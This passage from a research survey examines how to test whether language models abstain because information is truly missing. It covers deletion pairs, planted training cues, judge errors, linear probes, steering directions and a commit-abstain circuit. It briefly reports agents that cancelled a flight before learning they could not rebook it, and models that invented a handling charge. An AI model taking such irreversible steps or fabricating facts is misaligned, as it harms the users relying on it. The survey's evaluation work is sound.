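TreeCut compares problems missing a link with intact problems, so a model trained on them could learn to decide when to abstain by counting sentences. The trees make it easy to add a matched control in which the deleted link is irrelevant to the answer. Suppose the sandwich problem also gives the price of a pie in terms of burgers and the price of a cake in terms of pies. Removing the link between pies and burgers leaves two prices undetermined, but the sandwich still costs $11. A model that abstains whenever any price is undetermined would fail this test.

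### Restoring the missing item in other words

If a model abstains because a fact is missing, it should answer again once the fact is back, even in different words. Suppose the model correctly abstains on John's passage without "He married in Boston." The tester can then add one of three sentences:

- "His wedding took place in Boston" restores the fact, so the model should answer.
- "His office was in Boston" has the same length and the same place name, but the model should still abstain.
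- "His sister's wedding was in Boston" also mentions a wedding, and the model should again abstain.

A model that abstained only because a passage was shorter would answer in all three cases. One that matched words between the question and the passage might abstain in the first case, because "marry" doesn't appear. Moving the restored sentence would also show whether the model had learned to expect the fact at a particular position.

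The restoration test also shows whether a model missed a gap or simply couldn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found that models could answer logic problems correctly when given all the missing values, so difficulty with the logic didn't explain their errors on the incomplete versions. But a model can pass the test by checking only for the kinds of fact that were missing in its training examples.

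### Transfer to another kind of insufficiency

One can test whether a model has learned something more general by using a kind of insufficiency that its training didn't include. If the training examples were arithmetic problems with a missing number, the test might use ambiguous names. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?", with "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" as its answerable counterpart. The paper's 1,188 questions include answerable and unanswerable ones of similar length and meaning, though they are matched less closely than the questions in a deletion pair.

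Some kinds of insufficiency are much harder to recognise than others. Xie's team tested nine models, which abstained on an average of 65% of questions whose answers nobody knows and 70% of questions with false premises, but only 28% of questions that lacked context. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports a similar gap, with accuracies of 64–72% on questions with unknown answers and 17–42% on questions that lacked context. An average across these kinds can therefore hide a weakness in recognising missing context.

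Because the kinds differ so much, a test should compare the trained model with the same model before training. Suppose training raises abstention on ambiguous names from 28% to 45% and on clear names from 3% to 5%. The difference between the two rates grows from 25 points to 40, which is good evidence of transfer. If abstention on clear names rises to 20% instead, the difference is still 25 points, and the model has only become more cautious.

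Transfer from one kind of unanswerable question to another rules out the possibility that the model has only learned to recognize one way of damaging an input. The two kinds may still share a cue, for example if the same language model wrote all the unanswerable questions. Giving a model tools can also change the results. When Xie and colleagues let the models search for information, abstention on questions that lacked context fell from 28% to 22%.

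### Planting a cue on purpose

If a tester suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, the simplest check is to add the cue to answerable inputs and see whether the model abstains. The added sentences that misled models on SQuAD 2.0 worked this way. The tester should also remove the cue from some insufficient inputs and see whether the model still abstains, because a model may abstain only when the cue is present, even if the cue doesn't always make it abstain.

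A stricter method is to plant a cue during training, so that the experimenter knows exactly what the model could have learned. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a template, although it covers tool use rather than abstention. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web index label. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the tag.

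On school mathematics, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Adding the tag changed these rates by less than two percentage points for a model trained without it. The tag did not affect which tool was useful, so the model had learned to respond to the tag itself.

Two further experiments suggest when such a habit forms. Yang and colleagues attached tags that looked like computer code to the factual questions, and these had little effect, which suggests that a cue's meaning matters. They also varied how consistently another cue, an instruction about the answer's format, went with the search questions. This cue increased searches on the harder problems by 21.7 percentage points at 100% consistency and by 11.7 points at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. They ran each configuration only once, so the exact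 threshold is uncertain.

To adapt this to abstention, one could attach a meaningless tag to most of the insufficient training questions and then test all four combinations. A model might abstain at these rates:

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient question | 95% | 50% |
| Answerable question | 40% | 5% |

The tag alone raises abstention on answerable questions by 35 points, and missing information alone raises it by 45, so the model has partly learned to respond to each. A test that resembled the training data would make the model look excellent, because it would compare only the 95% and 5% abstention rates. Comparing a tag such as "[INCOMPLETE]" with an arbitrary one such as "[B7]" would show whether the tag's meaning matters here too.

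One can also use a planted cue to check the other tests. If a model is known to rely on a tag and a set of deletion pairs doesn't reveal that reliance, the set would probably miss natural cues too. But success with one planted cue doesn't show that a model ignores cues nobody has thought of.

### Asking what is missing

Another test, based on the idea behind Abstain-R1's reward, is whether the model can identify the missing information. A model that has detected a gap should be able to do this, whereas one that is generally reluctant to answer would output only "I don't know".

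In QuestBench, Li and colleagues give models problems that each lack one necessary fact and have them choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. Models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete problem. The list makes scoring easy, but it also reveals that something may be missing. A fairer test of whether a model notices the gap would record its ordinary reply before asking what information it needs.

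When several facts are missing, Huang and colleagues compare the model's list of missing facts with the smallest set that would determine the answer. One of their measures divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number of distinct items across the two. If the missing facts concern gills, eggs and feathers, and the model lists gills, feathers and wings, it scores 2/4. Models often failed to find the right set, even when told how many facts were missing, which helped only slightly. They also tended to stop asking questions too early.

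Recent models do much better on simple school mathematics written as equations, which Huang and colleagues found almost too easy to be useful. A variable with no value, like the undefined y in the Abstain-R1 example, is easy to spot, so the test needs less obvious gaps. Even when a model correctly explains what is missing, it may have produced the explanation after deciding to abstain, rather than abstaining for that reason. The evidence would be stronger if the tester supplied the item the model named and the model then answered correctly.

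### Errors by the judge

Most of these tests depend on judging whether a reply counts as an abstention, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Gu and colleagues had people check their judge model using guidelines that count an expression of uncertainty as abstention but exclude an answer based on an invented premise. A reply like "Probably New York, though the passage doesn't say" is difficult to classify because it arguably fits both descriptions.

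Xie and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a person on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. The two agreed on 84. In 10 of the other 16 cases, only the judge labelled the reply an abstention, so it overstated the abstention rate by about four points. Xie's team regard this bias as acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model, but all 100 replies also came from GPT-4o-mini. Three different judges agreed with one another about abstention 92.3% of the time, but this is evidence of accuracy only if they don't share the same mistakes.

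Paired scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. Let a be a model's true abstention rate, s the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises and f the share of other replies that it mistakes for abstentions. The measured rate is

m = sa + f(1 − a) = f + (s − f)a.

If s and f are the same for both versions of a pair, subtracting one rate from the other cancels f and leaves the true difference multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, model A's difference falls from 20 points to 16 and model B's from 55 to 44, so B stays ahead. But a model may hedge more when information is missing and still give an answer. The judge would then make more false identifications on the insufficient versions, and part of the measured difference would come from those mistakes.

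People should therefore check replies to both versions without knowing which version each reply came from. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies as full, partial or no abstention, used half to improve their judge and kept the other half to measure its accuracy. They chose the sample to include both correct and incorrect abstentions, which is useful because a random sample may contain few mistakes of one kind.

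Some tests don't need a judge. TreeCut checks for the word "unknown" in the final answer, and VisionTrap has models return the number 5, though a model that misunderstands such an instruction will get a misleading score. For agents, actions matter as well as text. Liu and colleagues found that some agents cancelled a flight, discovered they couldn't rebook it, and only then reported the problem. A judge that read only the final message might count this as an abstention, so the researchers also check the record of actions for steps like the cancellation.

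## Do models represent missing information internally?

A model's reply to an insufficient input doesn't show whether the model detected that information was missing. Its written reasoning sometimes does, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, but the reasoning may leave out some of what the model computes. With open models, researchers can also examine the internal numbers the model uses to produce its reply.

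### Probes and steering directions

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. A score above a threshold counts as a prediction that the input lacks enough information to answer. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

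Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs, replacing h with

h + αd,

where d is a direction in the space of hidden states and α sets the strength. A common choice for d is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state for unanswerable questions minus the average for answerable ones. If adding it makes the model abstain more often than adding a random direction of the same size does, the direction has a causal effect on abstention.

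Hidden states also carry information about length, topic and wording, so a probe can learn a surface cue. If all the unanswerable questions in a dataset are short, a probe can succeed by measuring length. Success on a second dataset doesn't always rule this out. Kamiński and colleagues trained their word-based classifier on SelfAware and tested it on KUQ, a similar collection, and also did the reverse. Its AUROC was 0.89–0.91 because both collections combine answerable questions from ordinary quiz-like datasets with unanswerable ones written separately.

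The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that best steers the model. Suppose missing information raises two numbers in the hidden state by the same amount, but the second number also varies a lot with topic. A good probe would rely mostly on the first number. To imitate the effect of missing information, we would instead raise both equally, following the difference between the mean hidden states for incomplete and complete inputs (the mean difference). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this pattern for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. The separation was less clear for a direction meant to represent "unknown".

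### A direction for unanswerable questions

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed the mean difference at every layer and at several token positions just before the model's reply. To choose among these candidates, they added each one to the hidden state and measured the average of

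ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the direction that raised this most, then used it as a probe. The comparison below is with a classifier trained on hidden states in the usual way:

| | Direction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the same dataset, Llama | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| F1 on the same dataset, Gemma | 82.4 | 87.8 |
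| Average fall in recall on other datasets | 7.4% | 30.2% |

Recall here is the share of unanswerable questions that the method detects. The trained classifier did better on familiar data, but its performance dropped far more on new data, presumably because it had learned more patterns specific to the first dataset.

The transfer is fairly good evidence because the four datasets make questions unanswerable in different ways. For SQuAD 2.0, people wrote new, unanswerable questions about the same passages. The versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue (whose questions combine several facts) instead replace a passage containing the answer with a similar one that doesn't. A direction that detected only the odd wording of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions would have little to detect in those two datasets.

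The threshold transferred less well. Scores for all questions tended to be higher on some datasets than on others, so a threshold set on one dataset could be badly wrong on another. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled examples from the new dataset, transferred directions did only 2.6% worse on average than directions found on that dataset. The transferred directions reached F1 scores of 71–79 on SelfAware but only 59–62 on questions with false premises.

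Steering at full strength by adding the direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones, while subtracting it cut these rates to 19% and 2%. But the researchers had selected the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so some success was to be expected. A direction that made the models more inclined to abstain whatever the passage contained would have the same effect. The classification results are therefore better evidence that the direction tracks missing information.

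### Uneven transfer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got much less consistent results with Gemma 2. They compared linear probes with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognizable concept. On SQuAD 2.0, probes reached 85–90% accuracy and the best single features reached about 80%.

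The researchers then tested these probes and features on other kinds of question. At one layer, the probe and several features did well on equations with undefined variables, but at an earlier layer they did considerably worse. A few features matched the probe on Sulem's simple questions about when and where events happened. The features did badly on yes/no questions, and the probe did badly on questions about the ages of people mentioned in a short text. Other features did work well on the yes/no questions, the equations and the age questions, but the search on SQuAD 2.0 had not found them. Combining several features improved results on SQuAD 2.0 but did not beat the best single feature on the other kinds of question.

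Some of this variation could occur even if models have a general signal for missing information. Knowing a celebrity's age depends on memory, so a probe for missing information wouldn't necessarily work on those questions. Heindrich and colleagues also used trained probes, the kind that transferred poorly for Lavi's team. They judged the probes by accuracy, which drops when the threshold shifts. But a shifted threshold can't explain why the useful features differed between datasets.

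Convincing evidence that models have one general signal for missing information would require a probe trained on one kind, such as a number absent from an arithmetic problem, to work on another, such as a passage that lacks the answer. Transfer should also work with the training and test datasets swapped, and the layer should be chosen without the test dataset's labels. The datasets should share no obvious cues, and a classifier based on words alone should fail the same test. Deleting irrelevant information should not change the probe's score.

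Kamiński and colleagues met several of these conditions, using six models with about 8 to 31 billion parameters:

| Probe trained and tested on | AUROC on the test dataset |
|---|---|
| Two sets of maths problems with missing information | 0.77–0.97 |
| Two sets of passages without the answer | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and passages, at one layer | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, at another layer | 0.38–0.94 |
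| Trained on SelfAware, tested on maths | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer between datasets of the same kind was reliable. Wording alone is unlikely to explain this, because two of these datasets consist of closely matched versions of the same problem, and the word-based classifier failed on them. Transfer between maths and passages ranged from excellent to worse than chance, depending on the model and layer.

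The SelfAware probe's failure on maths could be evidence for separate signals, or the probe may have relied on SelfAware's distinctive wording, which is useless for maths problems. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that a question's words could predict, the AUROC rose to 0.77–0.80 in three models and stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 in the other three. They consider it unresolved whether there is a separate signal.

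Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations where a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. At the middle and late layers of three of the four models, their AUROC was 0.20–0.55, so some probes tended to rank incomplete conversations as more complete than finished ones. Probes trained on conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but much of that came from the number of messages so far. Among conversations with the same number of messages, a word-based classifier did about as well as the probes.

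*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares the directions for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. It derives each direction from 64 pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase. These directions steered the model more strongly than directions derived from separately collected prompts, which probably included unrelated differences between the two prompt sources.

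The similarity between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.16 for ambiguity and unknown facts, 0.19 for unknown facts and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the three directions overlap somewhat but are mostly different. Steering with the ambiguity direction also reduced abstention on unknown facts, but it hardly affected responses to harmful requests.

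### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues asked which parts of a model determine whether it answers. They began with the scores the model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. Let z_c be the highest score for a token that starts an answer and z_a the highest for one that starts an abstention. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = z_c − z_a.

A positive margin Δ means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

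The researchers tested ten models on 1,000 questions each from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91, averaging 0.81. So models were usually less inclined to answer unanswerable questions, but often not by enough to abstain.

The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. To find the components that matter, Nguyen's team gave each one a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on), then trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, once with an added push toward 1 for every setting and once with an added push toward 0. Components that stayed on despite the push toward 0 are "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed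 off despite the push toward 1 are "abstention-promoting". Together they form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all components. The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in the model than the abstention-promoting ones.

The names are slightly misleading, because training turns a component on when it contributes more to the margin for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. A commitment component is therefore one that helps to tell the two apart. This would explain why removing the commitment components, surprisingly, caused many more flips from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). Removing them also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. Removing the abstention components lowered it by only 0.03.

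The researchers also amplified each group by up to three times. The last column averages the two error rates:

| | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% | 30.6% |

Amplification affects abstention, but it reduces one type of error while increasing the other, much as moving a threshold does. Reading the components separately was more useful. A small network trained on their individual contributions raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%, whereas the same network trained on randomly chosen components stayed at about 69%. Adding the contributions together to get the margin evidently loses information. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, but judging by these figures, the network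 would still have let the model answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

This network improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets not used in training, HotpotQA and SelfAware. The SelfAware result is weak evidence of a general signal, because the network had trained on KUQ, and Kamiński's word-based classifier transferred well between KUQ and SelfAware without access to hidden states.

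### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models on problems from the hallucination tax dataset. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. In one failure, a model made up a $9.99 handling charge to calculate the cost of an appliance. In another, it repeated the same reasoning about an undefined operation, ⊗, until it ran out of tokens. Linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end.

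Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked the model either to answer or to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many models that eventually gave an answer could abstain or explain the flaw when interrupted earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they had already detected the flaw, because asking for an explanation implies that the question is flawed. Asking for the same explanation on answerable problems would show how often models invent flaws. Probe results from the end of the reasoning are also weaker evidence, because the model may have already written "the problem doesn't define ⊗" and the probe could be detecting that written doubt.

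Even so, a system that monitored the hidden states and encouraged the model to abstain when they suggested the problem was flawed raised one Llama-based model's abstention rate from 16.9% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point.

Pramono and colleagues found a comparable gap for video. Their benchmark, TRAPSBench, has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. In the unanswerable version, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic process has finished, or the video is intact but the question can't be answered from it. The score is

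accuracy × max(0, a − b),

where a is the abstention rate on unanswerable versions and b the rate on answerable ones. Without a prompt about abstaining, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It abstained on 49% of unanswerable versions, or 78% when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes trained on one kind of unanswerable version detected other kinds with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each test. The results changed little when they kept only the unanswerable versions that the model had confidently answered. A probe trained on videos where a wall hid the outcome also worked on unanswerable questions about intact videos, which wall detection alone wouldn't explain. Placing the same wall in front of something irrelevant would be another useful test.

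Steering gave mixed results. When the prompt allowed abstention, directions from the hidden-outcome videos and their unanswerable questions raised abstention on answerable chaotic videos from 11% to 75%. Directions from the chaotic videos and their questions raised it only to 15% on the hidden-outcome set, although the direction from unfinished chaotic videos worked well on other chaotic videos. Pramono's team suggest that a wall hiding the outcome makes the missing evidence obvious, whereas a video that stops early still looks complete.

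Some of the strongest evidence that models have a signal they fail to use comes from questions with no possible answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 models on impossible maths and code, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. One direction separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. The signal was present even in models not yet trained to follow instructions, and it was much stronger than a signal for difficulty. When the questions were matched for length, the AUROC was still 0.80.

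This direction was almost perpendicular to the one for refusing dangerous requests, with an average cosine of 0.09. It was closer to a direction for pointing out that a question was invalid, with a cosine of 0.40. In the best cases, steering changed the models' behavior 33–52 percentage points more often than steering with a random direction did. Du and Hu conclude that models represent the impossibility but don't reliably reflect it in their replies.

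However, an impossible question, such as one that asks for an undefined cotangent, isn't missing information, because no added context would make it answerable. On SQuAD 2.0's passages, steering the models to treat answerable questions as invalid had an effect of only 4–24 points. Steering in the opposite direction couldn't be tested because the models almost never abstained on these passages without steering.

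### Two readings of the evidence

Models may already represent missing information, in which case training only needs to connect that signal to abstention. Lavi's transfer results and the signal in Du and Hu's untuned models support this view. So does the ease with which prompts and monitoring change behavior, since a prompt is unlikely to teach a model to detect something it couldn't detect before.

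On the other reading, the supposed signal is several cues, each tied to particular tasks. Heindrich's results and the unreliable transfer between maths and passages favour this reading. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) add evidence in *Dr. No*, where they steered models using sparse-autoencoder features. Steering helped a vision-language model more when the image and question didn't match than when the right answer was missing from the options. In a text model, it worked on maths but less well on MuSiQue. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that control over abstention is "source-dependent rather than governed by a single universal signal".

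Some models may lack a usable internal signal that information is missing, which would leave training with nothing to connect abstention to. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) reports that a probe on InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, reached an AUROC of 0.77 on its training questions but 0.51, about chance, on new ones.

The results best fit the idea that models have several internal signals for missing information, each fairly general within one kind of insufficiency but only partly shared between kinds. If so, training on passages that lack the answer should help with other such passages but may not help with ambiguous names. Steering experiments suggest another limit. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions, the models abstained 18–44 percentage points more often where they had given wrong answers inconsistently,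 but only 2–5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

Fine-tuning may also bypass a useful signal. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that training a model to judge answerability makes its judgements reflect features of the training source and become less accurate on other data.

To test whether a fine-tuned model uses the existing signal or a surface cue, a researcher could start before fine-tuning, using arithmetic problems with missing numbers to find a direction in the hidden states that tracks missing information. The researcher would then check the direction on John's passage, where the score along it should rise when the sentence about his wedding is removed but not when the sentence about chemistry is. After fine-tuning, the researcher would remove that direction from the hidden states. If the model had learned to abstain by using the existing signal,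 it should go back to answering "New York". If it still abstained, it would be relying on something else, and the researcher could add a suspected cue to answerable passages to see whether it makes the model abstain.
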